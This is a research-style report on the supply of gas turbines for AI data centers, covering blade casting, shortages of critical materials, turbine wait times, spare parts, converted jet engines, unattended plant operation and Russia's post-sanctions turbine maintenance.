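A first-stage blade starts as a bar of nickel alloy. An alloy maker melts nickel with cobalt, chromium, aluminum, tungsten, tantalum and often rhenium in a vacuum, which keeps oxygen away from the aluminum. The alloy must be very pure, because even a few parts per million of sulfur can make the blade's protective oxide flake off. Several companies in the United States, Europe and Japan can make such alloys, including Cannon-Muskegon, which Precision Castparts owns.

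A ceramic core forms the cooling channels inside the blade. The core maker presses a silica-based paste into a steel die, then fires the molded piece. The core can be less than a millimeter thick in places, but it has to hold its shape while metal at about 1,500 °C flows around it. If it shifts by a few tenths of a millimeter, one wall of the blade comes out too thin and the foundry scraps the casting. The largest foundries make their own cores, and a few ceramics companies, such as Britain's Morgan Advanced Materials, sell cores to other foundries. Pandey and colleagues rank blades and cores as the scarcest parts of a gas turbine and report a shortage of the ceramics used to make the cores.

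The foundry then makes a mold by investment casting, or the lost-wax method. Workers mold a wax copy of the blade around the core, dip it repeatedly in ceramic slurry and cover each wet layer with grit. Once the shell has dried, which can take days, steam melts out the wax. Hundreds of foundries use this method for products such as pump parts and golf clubs.

Far fewer foundries can grow a single crystal. The foundry pours the metal into the hot shell in a vacuum furnace, with the bottom of the shell resting on a cooled copper plate. Many crystals start to grow at the plate, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through to the blade. The furnace then lowers the shell out of the heated zone so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. At a typical speed of 3 mm a minute, a 10 cm blade takes about half an hour. If the temperature or speed is wrong, stray grains form and weaken the blade.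 Heavy-duty blades are harder to cast because they are much longer and thicker. Foundries find the right settings for each design through trial castings and keep those settings secret.

After casting, a hot caustic solution dissolves the core. The foundry heats the blade to around 1,300 °C, just below its melting point, to even out the alloy. X-rays show whether the crystal points in the right direction, and acid etching reveals stray grains.

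Grinding machines shape the blade's root, which has to fit its slot in the turbine disc to within about a hundredth of a millimeter. Lasers or electric sparks then drill the cooling holes, many only half a millimeter wide. The drill has to enter at a shallow angle and stop before it hits the opposite wall. Good aerospace machine shops can do both jobs if they have the drawings and the right fixtures.

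Coating is more specialized. The blade first gets a metal layer rich in aluminum, which resists oxidation. Many jet-type blades then get a ceramic layer of zirconia mixed with yttria. An electron beam vaporizes the ceramic, which settles on the blade as microscopic columns. The columns can move apart as the metal expands, so the coating cracks less easily. The electron-beam machines cost millions of dollars, and few companies besides the engine makers have them, among them Linde and the American repair company Chromalloy. Many vanes and larger blades need only a sprayed ceramic, which more workshops can apply. Inspectors blow air through the finished blade to check that every channel is open.

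Other hot parts are easier to make. Many vanes and the blades of some older turbines are ordinary castings with many crystal grains. Combustor liners are mostly sheet metal that a skilled workshop can cut, form, weld and coat.

### The foundries and their aviation customers

Howmet's engine division makes seamless rings, rotating parts and structural parts as well as cast airfoils such as blades, according to Henry Fund (2025), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa. The fund expected the division to grow by 11% in 2026, but Howmet Aerospace (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Howmet Aerospace Q3 2026* (2026) report growth of 32% in the second quarter and 33% in the third.

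Turbine owners compete with airlines and air forces for this capacity. The four groups' customers include GE Aerospace, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and the French engine maker Safran. In the second quarter, Howmet's engine division increased its sales to commercial aviation by 37% and to gas turbine makers by 38%. Some engine makers, including Rolls-Royce in England and Pratt & Whitney in North Carolina, also cast blades themselves, but mainly for their own engines.

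Howmet Aerospace is expanding quickly. It expects to invest more than $500 million in 2026 and even more in 2027, and its engine division added about 485 employees in the second quarter. By then the company had finished negotiating with the last of its seven major gas turbine customers, some of which already wanted more parts. Howmet's gas turbine revenue rose 45% in the third quarter. The chief executive told investors that demand supports the company's outlook beyond 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Howmet Posts 45% Gas Turbine Revenue Growth and Claims Market Share Gains* (2026).

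The supply of blades has probably grown more slowly than Howmet's revenue. Some of the revenue growth may come from higher prices, and Howmet's chief executive attributes some of it to taking market share from competitors.

### Rhenium, cobalt and yttrium

Rhenium makes single-crystal alloys more resistant to creep. Many of these alloys contain about 3% rhenium, so a 200-gram blade would hold about 6 grams. Miners recover rhenium as a by-product of copper and molybdenum, so they can't easily produce more when blade makers want it. Chile is the largest source. Recyclers can also recover rhenium from scrapped blades.

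Cobalt is in most blade alloys and is the main ingredient of some vanes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and China refines most of it. Congo introduced export quotas in October 2025. Blade makers need much less cobalt than battery makers, so they can usually outbid them in a shortage.

Yttrium, the only rare earth of the three, is a more immediate political risk. China produces nearly all of it and began requiring export licenses in April 2025. Prices outside China then rose to many times their earlier level. In November 2025, China suspended a later, wider set of rare-earth controls until November 10, 2026, but not the license requirement for yttrium.

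However, maintaining turbines takes very little yttrium. A ceramic layer an eighth of a millimeter thick on a small blade contains roughly a quarter of a gram of yttria. Crusoe's 29 LM2500XPRESS turbines would need about ten hot-section services and overhauls a year, which would mean new coatings on some 800 first-stage blades if each turbine has 80 of them. That would take around 2 kg of yttria a year, even if the process wasted nine-tenths of it. Vanes and combustors would add to that, but a workshop could still store several years' supply in one room.

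### How long is the wait for a new turbine?

The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put global turbine orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while factories can build 60–70 GW a year. It named single-crystal blades as a key bottleneck and also cited a shortage of specialized workers, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). The 110 GW figure probably counts only one year's orders, because factories could clear a backlog of that size in less than two years and the actual waits are much longer.

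Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* (2026) describes turbine waits that stretch into the next decade. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), quotes a Wood Mackenzie analyst who puts the average wait in the United States at about six years. She also said that buyers and sellers were discussing deliveries in 2030 and 2031, only four to five years away. The six-year figure may include installation time. Mitsubishi Power's deliveries have also slipped to 2031, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

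The table compares these waits with the figures that Pandey and colleagues gave a year earlier.

| Equipment | Reported wait | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| New aeroderivative turbine | 18–36 months | December 2025 |
| New industrial turbine | 12–36 months | December 2025 |
| Used or refurbished industrial turbine | Under 12 months | December 2025 |
| New reciprocating engine | 15–24 months | December 2025 |
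| Converted jet engine from PROENERGY | 14–17 months | April 2026 |
| New gas turbine, US average | About six years | November 2026 |
| New 14.5 MW turbine from Solar | About five years | November 2026 |

The average probably includes many heavy-duty turbines, which already had long waits in 2025. The figure for the Solar turbine comes from a man in the used-equipment trade, who benefits if buyers think new machines are hard to get. Still, demand for small turbines was rising before these figures appeared. GE Vernova's orders for aeroderivative and other smaller units rose by about a third in the first three quarters of 2025, according to TechSpot.

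### Do spare parts take as long?

Even when a new turbine takes six years to arrive, a replacement blade may come sooner. The buyer of a new turbine has to wait for a place on the assembly line, and for a generator, a rotor and thousands of other parts. The owner of an existing turbine needs only a few castings, and may get them from a pool of repaired parts.

Manufacturers rarely publish lead times for service parts, so the evidence is thin. In 2013, when turbine factories were much less busy, LM2500 owners faced a nine-month lead time for new water-injection nozzles. One to two years is a reasonable guess for a set of new blades ordered today without a service contract, so an owner who expects to need blades in 2029 should order them in 2027.

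New turbines and spares often need identical castings from the same molds and furnaces. The manufacturer usually owns the dies, even when they are in another company's foundry, so it largely decides who gets the blades. It has good reasons to look after existing customers, because service is very profitable and it may owe compensation if a turbine under contract stands idle. An owner without a contract has less leverage.

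Manufacturers are still making spares in large numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Howmet sold about $560 million of spares for aircraft and gas turbines, 37% more than a year earlier. Spares made up about 22% of its revenue in the first half of the year, a larger share than in the past. Most of them probably went to aircraft, because Howmet's aviation business is much larger than its gas turbine business.

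Keeping a fleet running also takes far fewer blades than building it. At 80 first-stage blades per turbine, Crusoe's order for 29 LM2500XPRESS units required 2,320 of them. If depots scrapped a fifth of the blades at each hot-section service, the fleet would need about 160 new ones a year, so building the fleet took as many blades as 14 years of such replacements. The yearly need would rise once whole sets came due for replacement, but foundries could still support many existing turbines by diverting a small share of the blades meant for new ones. The shortage of castings therefore threatens companies that want to build new plants more than those that already have one, as long as manufacturers are willing to sell parts to existing plants.

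### Repair, independent makers and 3D printing

Better repair is the quickest way to reduce the need for new castings, although it only postpones a blade's replacement. If a depot scraps 10% of blades instead of 20%, the owner needs half as many new ones. Specialists such as Chromalloy, Sulzer and Liburdi can rebuild worn blade tips, renew coatings and sometimes save parts that the manufacturer would reject under its own rules.

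Independent companies also design and sell their own replacement blades, mainly for older heavy-duty turbines. One of the best known is PSM, which is owned by the Korean group Hanwha. To copy a blade, engineers cut up several samples, analyze the alloy, scan the internal channels and measure how much air flows through them. The company then has to pay for new dies and trial castings. The first good set can easily take two years, but later sets take much less time. Blades for turbines on the ground don't need approval from an aviation authority, although an insurer or service company may object to them.

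An independently designed blade may not ease the shortage, because its designer may have it cast by one of the same four groups. Blades cast elsewhere help more. Chromalloy has its own foundry in Florida, and there are other foundries in Japan, South Korea, India and China. Sanctions have also pushed companies in Iran and Russia to copy Western parts.

3D printing can already replace some castings. Siemens announced in 2017 that it had run printed blades at full speed and full load in a 13 MW SGT-400, the model that Meta's Socrates South plant is to use. A laser built the blades by melting thin layers of nickel-alloy powder. Printed metal normally has many small grains, so it creeps more easily than a single crystal. A short test can't show whether a printed blade would last 25,000 hours. Researchers have printed single crystals in the laboratory, but printed single-crystal blades have not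 become standard in turbines.

3D printing is more useful for fuel nozzles and burner tips than for blades, which carry heavier loads. For conventional casting, a printer can also make the ceramic core without a steel die, which can save an independent maker months when it develops a new blade.

### Used turbines

Used turbines can serve as extra generators or as a source of parts. Sellers ask about $1.5–1.7 million per megawatt for used machines in good condition and about $1.3 million per megawatt for refurbished ones, according to Bot Mutiny. New turbines cost $2–2.5 million per megawatt. Individual deals can be much cheaper. Two used 14.5 MW Solar turbines recently sold for a total of $12.5 million, about $0.43 million per megawatt, while two new ones would have cost about $35 million.

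An AI company could afford to buy a turbine just for its parts. One of the Solar machines cost $6.25 million, about what the computing it could power would earn in two weeks. But its hot section might be nearly worn out, and blades from one version of a turbine don't always fit another. The supply of turbines to take apart also shrinks whenever a developer puts one back into service.

Demand is pushing up prices. The head of the service company EthosEnergy called the market "very, very hot right now". Manufacturers can't add to the supply of used turbines, so it will shrink as buyers restart the best of the idle machines.

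### Converted jet engines

Retired aircraft offer a much larger stock of hot-section parts. *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers* (Pope, 2026) describes two companies that turn old aircraft engines into generators. PROENERGY's PE6000 uses an overhauled core from the CF6-80C2, an engine found on the Boeing 747. FTAI Aviation's Mod-1 uses the core of the CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. The Mod-1 delivered 23 MW of continuous power in tests.

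These projects now involve large orders. Crusoe has ordered 13 PE6000s, totaling 650 MW, for delivery by summer 2027. FTAI has contracts for more than 100 generators in 2027 and 2028, including a $1.465 billion order from an unnamed cloud company. InternetUA reports that the eight converted turbines at xAI's Mississippi site are also PROENERGY units.

These engines are easier to maintain because there are so many of them. Manufacturers have built more than 30,000 CFM56s, and workshops around the world know how to take them apart. When the British company AerFin bought three for their parts, its technicians were able to return one to service by installing two sound modules from another. A campus with Mod-1 generators could swap cores between engines in the same way. Used engines should remain available for years as airlines replace older aircraft. In October, FTAI agreed to supply United Airlines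 with a serviceable CFM56 and buy the worn engine it replaces.

Retired CF6-80C2 aircraft engines could also supply parts to some LM6000 owners, because the two models have many parts in common. LM2500 owners would gain less, because their turbine comes from an earlier branch of the CF6 family and few aircraft with those engines are left.

But airlines want the same parts. FTAI's chief executive told investors that engines headed for disassembly are "worth more to us" than their parts would sell for. If generator companies keep outbidding parts dealers, fewer blades from old engines will reach airlines and turbine owners.

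There is also little public evidence of how long the converted engines last under constant load. An airliner's engine works hardest for a few minutes at takeoff, while a campus generator may run at high output all year. One PROENERGY turbine had run for 750 hours by 2023, about a month of continuous use. The first campuses to use these machines for their main power will have to find out how often the cores need replacing.

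### New turbine makers and AI companies

Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, is selling a gas turbine based on its planned jet engine. Crusoe has ordered 1.2 GW of these turbines. Pandey and colleagues explain that Boom could enter the market quickly because most of the engineering and manufacturing carries over from the aircraft engine. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has sold 1.9 GW of heavy-duty turbines to xAI.

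New makers increase the supply of turbines only if they can get blades. If Boom buys castings from the established foundries, it will wait in the same queue as GE and Siemens Energy. There are also no older Boom turbines to take used parts from, so early owners would depend on Boom even more than LM2500 owners depend on GE.

No AI company appears to be making turbine blades yet, but at least one has considered it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make blades and vanes themselves because the few companies that cast them had such long backlogs. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has more relevant experience than other AI companies because it already casts nickel-alloy parts for its rocket engines. But a power turbine's blades have to last for years, much longer than the few minutes a rocket engine runs at a time.

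A wealthy company could buy the furnaces and hire experienced staff, then start with the simpler vanes. It would probably need two or three years to build the foundry and produce good single-crystal blades, and longer to learn whether they survive a full service interval. To make parts for its existing turbines, it would also have to get the manufacturers' drawings or copy the blades, as independent companies do.

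## How long can a gas plant run with nobody on site?

A gas turbine plant in good condition could probably run for several weeks with nobody on site, as long as a remote control room could restart its machines after trips. Some of the turbines might run for months. The first machines to stop would probably do so because of smaller faults that a technician could often fix in an hour, such as an oil leak, a clogged filter or a failed sensor, rather than worn blades.

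### What people do at a running plant

Riverview Energy Systems' *Malfunction Abatement Plan* (2022) lists the routine work at a small Michigan power plant with two Solar turbines. The plant burns landfill gas, which is dirtier than pipeline gas, but a campus with similar turbines would need most of the same work. The table's last column adds what a remote control room could do with suitable equipment.

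| How often | Work on site | What a control room could do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Look for leaks and worn hoses, listen for unusual noises, check the oil level | Read the gauges and watch cameras |
| Monthly | Sample the oil, check batteries and wiring | Read oil sensors |
| Every six months | Wash the compressor, change oil filters and the outer layer of the air filters, calibrate shutdown devices, do a borescope inspection | Compare sensors to spot one that drifts |
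| Yearly | Take apart and clean the compressor's bleed valve, check that gearbox and generator line up, change the controller's battery | Watch for changes in vibration |

Many of the jobs are small. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) power plant standards list greasing, adding oil and tightening the packing that seals moving shafts among the tasks on a routine round. Operators also look for slow changes. *Operation Maintenance Schedule for YAMAMA GT6* (Friberg, 2005) tells the operators of four Siemens industrial turbines to compare their log with the previous week's.

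These turbines have paired oil filters. When one filter clogs, the operator sends the oil through the other and replaces the dirty one. If nobody replaced it, the second filter would eventually clog too.

Sensors need calibration because one that drifts can shut down a healthy turbine or miss a real fault. Technicians at Riverview check every warning and shutdown device twice a year.

After a trip, somebody has to find out why the machine stopped. For example, if the airflow through a Riverview compressor becomes unstable, the operator shuts the turbine down immediately and tries one restart. If the problem returns, the operator calls Solar. An operator could do all of this from a remote control room, but couldn't replace a broken part from there.

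The Riverview plan recommends keeping 20 spare fuel injectors for the 40 in use, two main gas valves, a starter motor, a controller, and dozens of seals, fuses and relays, but no turbine blades. The manufacturer can ship most other parts within 24 hours, so the plant doesn't need a large stock as long as deliveries continue.

### Supplies that run out

Turbines use far less oil than piston engines because the oil never touches the burning gas. Some oil still escapes as mist or through worn seals. A turbine with 200 liters to spare could run for five and a half months if it lost 0.05 liters an hour, but only six weeks if it lost 0.2. A leaking hose could empty the tank in a day.

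Air filters usually last for months, but a dust storm or wildfire smoke can shorten their life to days. Some filter systems clean themselves with pulses of compressed air. As filters clog, the turbine loses power before it has to stop. Compressor washing is less urgent, since a dirty compressor mainly reduces output and increases fuel use.

Ammonia runs out faster. Many plants spray it into the exhaust ahead of a catalyst, where it turns nitrogen oxides (NOx) into nitrogen and water. A 34 MW turbine whose catalyst cuts NOx from 25 to 2.5 parts per million would use roughly 30 liters of a 19% ammonia solution an hour. A 40,000-liter tank would last that turbine about eight weeks. A plant with 29 such turbines would need about one tanker delivery a day. A turbine can run without ammonia, but the plant would then normally violate its air permit.

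Some turbines also need very pure water, which they inject into the combustor to lower the flame temperature and so reduce NOx. Any minerals in the water would leave deposits on the blades. A turbine of this size may use around five tonnes an hour. The treatment equipment needs fresh filters and chemicals, or a truck has to bring new purification units. Combined Cycle Journal's *2019 Aeroderivative GT Best Practices* describes a hoist that one peaking plant installed to prevent injuries when replacing filters. Turbines with dry low-emission combustors, such as Crusoe's LM2500XPRESS units, don't need water to control NOx.

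### Plants run from a distant control room

Operators already start and stop turbines, change their output, tune their combustors and diagnose faults from control rooms hundreds of kilometers away. Yokogawa's *Unified Operator Interface Solution Enables Remote Operation* describes controls that let operators in Melbourne run up to 12 turbines at AGL's Hallett plant, more than 900 km away. Yokogawa supplied the controls in 2002.

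Some gas plants have no permanent staff. GE Digital's *Remote Operations* (2020) mentions an American power company that manages zero-staff peaking plants on a stormy coast. Another customer starts a distant peaking plant remotely and looks into any problem before sending an operator. Technicians can visit a peaking plant while it is idle, but a turbine powering a data center campus has no such idle periods.

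Operators 150 km away have run the 300 MW Leipheim peaking plant in Germany since 2023, but it still has three maintenance workers on site, according to Power Magazine's *Autonomous Power Generation*, an article sponsored by Siemens Energy. COMPRESSORtech2's *Siemens building remotely operated power plant* describes what appears to be the same arrangement, with two people on the day shift. They wear helmet cameras so specialists in the control room can see what they see.

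A Volkswagen power plant with SGT-800 turbines can run for up to 72 hours without operators on site. It follows remote load commands, responds to abnormal conditions and can shut itself down safely. The limit may come from German rules rather than the turbines, since those rules allow some steam boilers to run unsupervised for 72 hours. Power Magazine also reports that some sites could run for days or even weeks without any local or remote support, but gives no example longer than 72 hours.

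Baker Hughes sells upgrades meant to eliminate the need for the remaining on-site staff. Cameras replace routine rounds, and sensors in the oil reduce laboratory sampling from once or twice a month to once a year. This equipment mostly detects problems rather than fixing them. Combined Cycle Journal reports that technicians at PSEG, an American power company, also use movable cameras to check LM6000 turbine enclosures for leaks from outside, but someone still has to go in to tighten a leaking fitting.

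PROENERGY staffs two control centers around the clock, but its *Remote Operations Centers* presents them as a supplement to local crews.

### Pipeline stations and offshore platforms

Pipeline compressor stations are the closest precedent for an unattended campus plant. Many use the same turbine models as data centers to push gas along the pipeline, run for long periods and take their fuel from the pipeline. Emerson's *Keeping compressor stations online* notes that the stations are often remote and unmanned, and that any failure usually takes the machine offline.

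Pipeline companies rarely publish how often technicians visit their stations, but weekly or monthly visits seem common. A pipeline can tolerate a stopped turbine better than a data center can, because neighboring stations and the gas already in the pipe keep some gas flowing until a technician arrives.

Offshore platforms have better records, because every visit needs a boat or a helicopter. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016) surveys such platforms for Norway's petroleum regulator. The maintenance hours in the table are for older platforms with about ten wells.

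| Type of platform | Usual time between visits | Maintenance on board per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with process equipment | A day to a week | Not given |
| Simple, with a helicopter deck | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 hours |
| Simple, reached by boat | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 hours |
| Minimal, without a crane or process equipment | 6–24 months, in theory | Under 500 hours |

The simple platforms were very reliable. Three boat-access platforms in Denmark operated 98–99.5% of the time over three years. But they were fairly new, had only one to three wells each, and did little more than pass oil and gas into a pipeline. On the complex platforms, which are more like a power plant, about 60% of the maintenance was unscheduled.

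Designers achieved the longest intervals between visits by leaving out machines that need attention. Nielsen found that diesel engines on unstaffed platforms caused downtime, so owners preferred to bring in electricity by cable from a staffed platform. A campus that makes its own power can't leave out its generators. The other solution is to install more generators than the platform needs. Offshore's *Microturbines cut cost, risk to platform power* (2004) calls this the standard precaution and says that operators often run the generators at part load, hoping they will fail less often.

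Restarting is a problem offshore too. On most of the platform types Nielsen describes, someone may have to go there to reset the system after a shutdown that starts on the platform. The minimal type typically has cameras so that operators can check the equipment and reset it remotely.

Engine makers now aim for similar intervals. Wärtsilä's *Taking offshore operations onshore* describes dual-fuel engines designed to run for up to six months without planned maintenance on site, while specialists on land monitor and tune them. It gives no record of an installation that has done this, and the engines could still need visits for breakdowns during that time. Six months is also about the longest a high-speed engine could plausibly run on long-life oil and new spark plugs.

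### How small can the crew be?

Staffing plans from the COVID-19 pandemic give some idea of the smallest crew that companies were willing to rely on. In the spring of 2020, some power companies had essential staff live at work so that an outbreak could not leave a control room unstaffed. New York's grid operator, for instance, housed 37 people at its two control centers. Power plant owners made similar plans, with beds and food for a small group working 12-hour shifts, and many postponed large maintenance jobs.

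With two people on each shift, a simple plant would need four people living on site, plus one or two mechanics for repairs. So about half a dozen people could keep a moderate-sized turbine plant running for weeks or months, until an inspection or a larger repair required outside help. A plant with hundreds of piston engines would need more people, because its routine services come due every week.

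Remote control was available by then. AES, an American power company, was adopting GE Digital's system partly for what its site manager called "contingency operations". Companies still kept people on site, which suggests they did not trust remote control alone for a long emergency, although they may also have wanted to protect control rooms that had no remote backup.

### How often do turbines and engines stop?

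Manufacturers usually report availability, the share of time a machine is able to run, and reliability, the share of time it is not down for an unplanned outage. GE reports a reliability of more than 99.8% for its LM2500 gas turbine, or less than 18 hours of unplanned outages a year.

GE's *Cheaper, cleaner, faster power* lists availability of up to 98.2% for aeroderivative turbines and an average of 93% for reciprocating engines, which compares the best turbines with ordinary engines. GE also says that high-speed engines need 50 times as many maintenance events as the turbines. The service schedules for a 2 GW plant give a ratio of only about 16, so GE probably counts smaller jobs as well.

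Independent figures are less favorable. The American company Strategic Power Systems runs ORAP, a database of operating records collected directly from turbine owners. ORAP summaries have typically put the reliability of aeroderivatives at around 97–98%, which means 175 to 260 hours of forced outages a year.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) collects outage reports from power plants in the United States and Canada. Its basic forced-outage rate is

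forced-outage rate = forced-outage hours ÷ (forced-outage hours + running hours)

This formula makes peaking plants look unreliable. If a turbine runs for 600 hours a year and is down for repair for 300, its rate is 33%, even if nobody needed its power during most of the repair. NERC therefore also publishes a rate adjusted for demand. In recent years, the adjusted rate has been roughly 10% for stand-alone gas turbines and 5% for combined-cycle plants. Many of the stand-alone turbines are old and start often, so a newer campus turbine on a steady load should have a lower rate.

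However, these percentages don't show how long a turbine can run before someone has to visit. Eighteen hours of forced outages a year could mean 18 one-hour stops, or a single week-long repair every nine years. The percentages also depend on a crew to end each outage, and with nobody on site, the first fault that a control room can't clear stops the machine permanently.

The mean time between failures is a more useful measure of how long a plant can run unattended. A 2004 study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that gas turbines above 3 MW had a forced outage every 2,000 to 4,000 running hours or so on average, and the larger gas engines were in the same range. These averages presumably include outages that a remote restart could have ended.

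The public summaries from NERC and ORAP don't show what share of trips needs a person on site. Leaks, stuck valves and failed pumps need repairs, but trips caused by faulty readings, brief gas-pressure drops or electrical disturbances often clear without one. If half of all trips needed a person, a turbine that trips every 3,000 hours on average would need a visit every 6,000 hours.

If stops that need a person on site occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a turbine is still able to run after t hours is exp(−t/M), where M is the mean running time between those stops. Stops that end with a remote restart don't count.

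| Mean time between stops that need a person | Still able to run after one month | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 hours | 61% | 23% | 5% |
| 3,000 hours | 78% | 48% | 23% |
| 6,000 hours | 89% | 69% | 48% |

A few turbines will therefore run for a very long time even if the average one does not. *100,000 Hours Operation on an Aero-Derived Gas Turbine in a Process Application* (Dumbleton, 1984) describes a Rolls-Royce Avon aeroderivative turbine at an Esso refinery in Wales that once ran for 6,096 hours, or more than eight months, on a single start. If the turbine tripped every 3,000 hours on average, counting trips that ended with a quick restart, about one run in eight would last at least that long. The generating set had run for about 104,000 hours over 14 years, so one such run is not surprising.

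### Why an unattended plant would do worse

All these figures come from maintained machines. *Optimizing Maintenance for Pipeline Gas Turbine Machinery* notes that engineers have little failure data for choosing maintenance intervals because well-maintained gas turbines seldom fail. There is even less data on turbines that nobody maintains.

Daily rounds also keep some faults out of the forced-outage statistics. If an operator notices a hose rubbing against a bracket, a technician can replace it at the next convenient stop. NERC would not count that stop as a forced outage if the work could wait until after the weekend. With nobody on site, the hose could burst a month later, drain the oil and trip the turbine.

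One fault can also lead to others. Turbines usually have a backup for important parts such as oil pumps, so the first failure may not stop the turbine. A crew would repair the failed pump within days, but an unattended turbine would depend on the backup from then on. The constant rate in the table is therefore probably too optimistic for later months, when more backups have failed and the filters are dirtier.

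But people also cause failures. Nielsen reports that operating mistakes were a major source of trouble on unmanned platforms and advises owners to send crews who know the installation well. A turbine that runs steadily with its doors closed avoids these mistakes and the risks of reassembly. In the first weeks after a thorough service, this could offset much of the harm from missed rounds.

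## What happens when turbines run past their intervals or lose the manufacturer's support?

A turbine can keep running after its service falls due, and even after the manufacturer withdraws support. Most foreign turbines in Russia appear to have kept running since Siemens Energy and GE left in 2022 and 2023. Venezuela lost most of its fuel-burning capacity, but its power company had stopped paying suppliers years before sanctions cut off parts.

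### How much margin does an interval contain?

Manufacturers set maintenance intervals short enough that almost every turbine reaches the end of one without breaking down, with most worn parts still repairable. Turbines of the same model wear at different rates, so the interval has to suit the ones that wear fastest, and a typical turbine could run well beyond it.

A simple model gives an idea of how the risk grows. Suppose 1% of hot sections failed within an interval of 25,000 hours, and the risk per hour rose with the cube of the running time. The share that failed within t hours would then be

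share failed = 1 − 0.99^((t ÷ 25,000)⁴)

By this estimate, 5% of hot sections would fail by 37,500 hours, 15% by 50,000 and 56% by 75,000. Half would last longer than about 72,000 hours, nearly three times the service interval. The inputs are assumptions, because manufacturers rarely publish failure rates for hot parts. But if wear follows a curve like this, owners who skip a service may see few failures in the first year and many a few years later.

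GE's interval for the rotors of its heavy-duty turbines is 200,000 fired hours, which leaves a margin below the 250,000-hour design life that Williams gives in *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor*. Smaller parts often exceed their wear limits while the turbine still works. For example, the LM6000 whose worn fuel nozzles IHI rejected had still been in daily use.

By 2013, the GE 6B whose control data Williams analyzed had run for more than 50,000 hours without a major inspection. Inspectors that year found very few problems in the compressor or the hot section, but the turbine was only slightly past GE's usual 48,000-hour interval for a major inspection of this class.

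The turbine also averaged only 84% of its rated output, because the plant's steam customer could not take all the steam the plant could produce. In 2021, the turbine typically fired about 50 °F below its base-load temperature. If GE's formula for overfiring also held below base load, which GE does not assume, the hot parts would have worn at about 41% of the normal rate, and 50,000 hours would count as only 20,000. Williams uses a more cautious formula, which gives about 84% of the normal rate. The lower load probably helped the turbine run past its interval, but this case can't show how far past it a turbine at full load could run.

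*Maximizing Your ROI When Managing a Fleet*, an article Kelly-Detwiler wrote for GE, describes three ways an old rotor can fail. Strong vibration can force a shutdown of 30 to 45 days while a crew replaces the rotor. A piece can break off and wreck the turbine, which costs $10–20 million to repair. In rare cases, fragments burst through the casing and can kill people. Even without a breakdown, running a turbine past its interval can turn a part that a depot could have repaired into scrap, which matters most to an owner who can't buy new parts.

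Parts can also fail early. Kelly-Detwiler cites an American Airlines engine that burst at Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2016. Investigators traced the failure to a manufacturing flaw in a turbine disc that was still within its life limit. The engine was a CF6-80C2, the closest aircraft relative of the LM6000.

### Countries that lost their manufacturers

Three countries have had to maintain large numbers of turbines with little or no help from Western manufacturers.

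| | Russia | Iran | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of support | 2022–2023 | On and off for decades, most recently from 2018 | Unpaid bills from about 2013, then US sanctions |
| Size of the fleet | More than 100 foreign turbines, in plants totaling 22 GW | Plants totaling more than 48 GW built or begun by one Iranian group by 2015 | About 19 GW of fuel-burning plants |
| Effect on output | No large loss reported | Peak shortage of about 15 GW, mainly from too little construction | About 2.5 GW still working in May 2026 |
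| Main methods | Local repair, copied parts, lighter use | Licensed and copied designs, local parts | Stripping and moving units, improvised repair |

### Russia: repair and copied parts

Russia's power stations had more than 100 foreign gas turbines when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to bne IntelliNews. Siemens Energy withdrew that year. GE kept servicing existing plants until June 2023, when new US sanctions banned engineering services in Russia. Flin (2023) reported that GE's departure affected 5 GW of capacity and restricted access to original parts, technical drawings and databases. GE also closed its remote monitoring system to Russian plants, according to RBC-Ukraine's *General Electric stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* (2023).

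The power company Unipro, which had GE turbines at Surgut and Shatura, responded by setting up its own repair center. Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* reports that Unipro's specialists assessed the Surgut turbines at the end of 2023 and extended their operation until the next full inspection. Unipro also looked for contractors to restore worn parts from its warehouse, and Russian factories began copying parts that Unipro used to import. The company prepared for full inspections of one unit at Shatura in 2024 and two at Surgut in 2025.

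Other companies already had years of experience servicing turbines. Gazprom's energy group owns GEH Gas Turbine Service, which was set up in 2014 because its founders expected sanctions to drive out foreign service companies. From 2021 to 2023, it carried out 20 main inspections, including seven that extended a turbine's service life. Another company, STGT, took over Siemens' former joint venture near St. Petersburg, which had built and serviced turbines since 2011. www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026) reports that STGT looks after 34 large turbines in Russia and Belarus. In 2025, STGT did nine major inspections and restored about 4,500 components, including blades and combustor tiles.

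The example most similar to an AI campus is the overhaul of an LM6000 turbine at a power plant in Voronezh, owned by Kvadra, a subsidiary of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom. According to a Rosatom press release (2025), it was the first mid-life overhaul of such a turbine in Russia without the manufacturer, and preparing for it took about a year. Kvadra and its partners developed their own methods for restoring parts and applying coatings, replaced or restored more than 500 components, then reassembled and balanced the engine. Rosatom did not say whether the replacement parts were copies, old stock or pieces of other engines. A year later, the company reported almost 100 jobs on GE and Siemens turbines in 2025 and fewer unplanned repairs, according to www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (2026).

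Industry minister Anton Alikhanov told the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) in October that Russia could now service nearly every type of foreign turbine it uses by copying their parts, and that the remaining gaps would close in the coming years. The copies have not been in service long. Combustor tiles and cooled bolts for a Siemens SGT5-4000F entered service in July 2025 and had run for just over 4,000 hours when the trade journal *Gas Turbine Technologies* described them. STGT's first copied F-class blades, installed in 2025, passed their early inspections but have not had time to complete a typical service interval.

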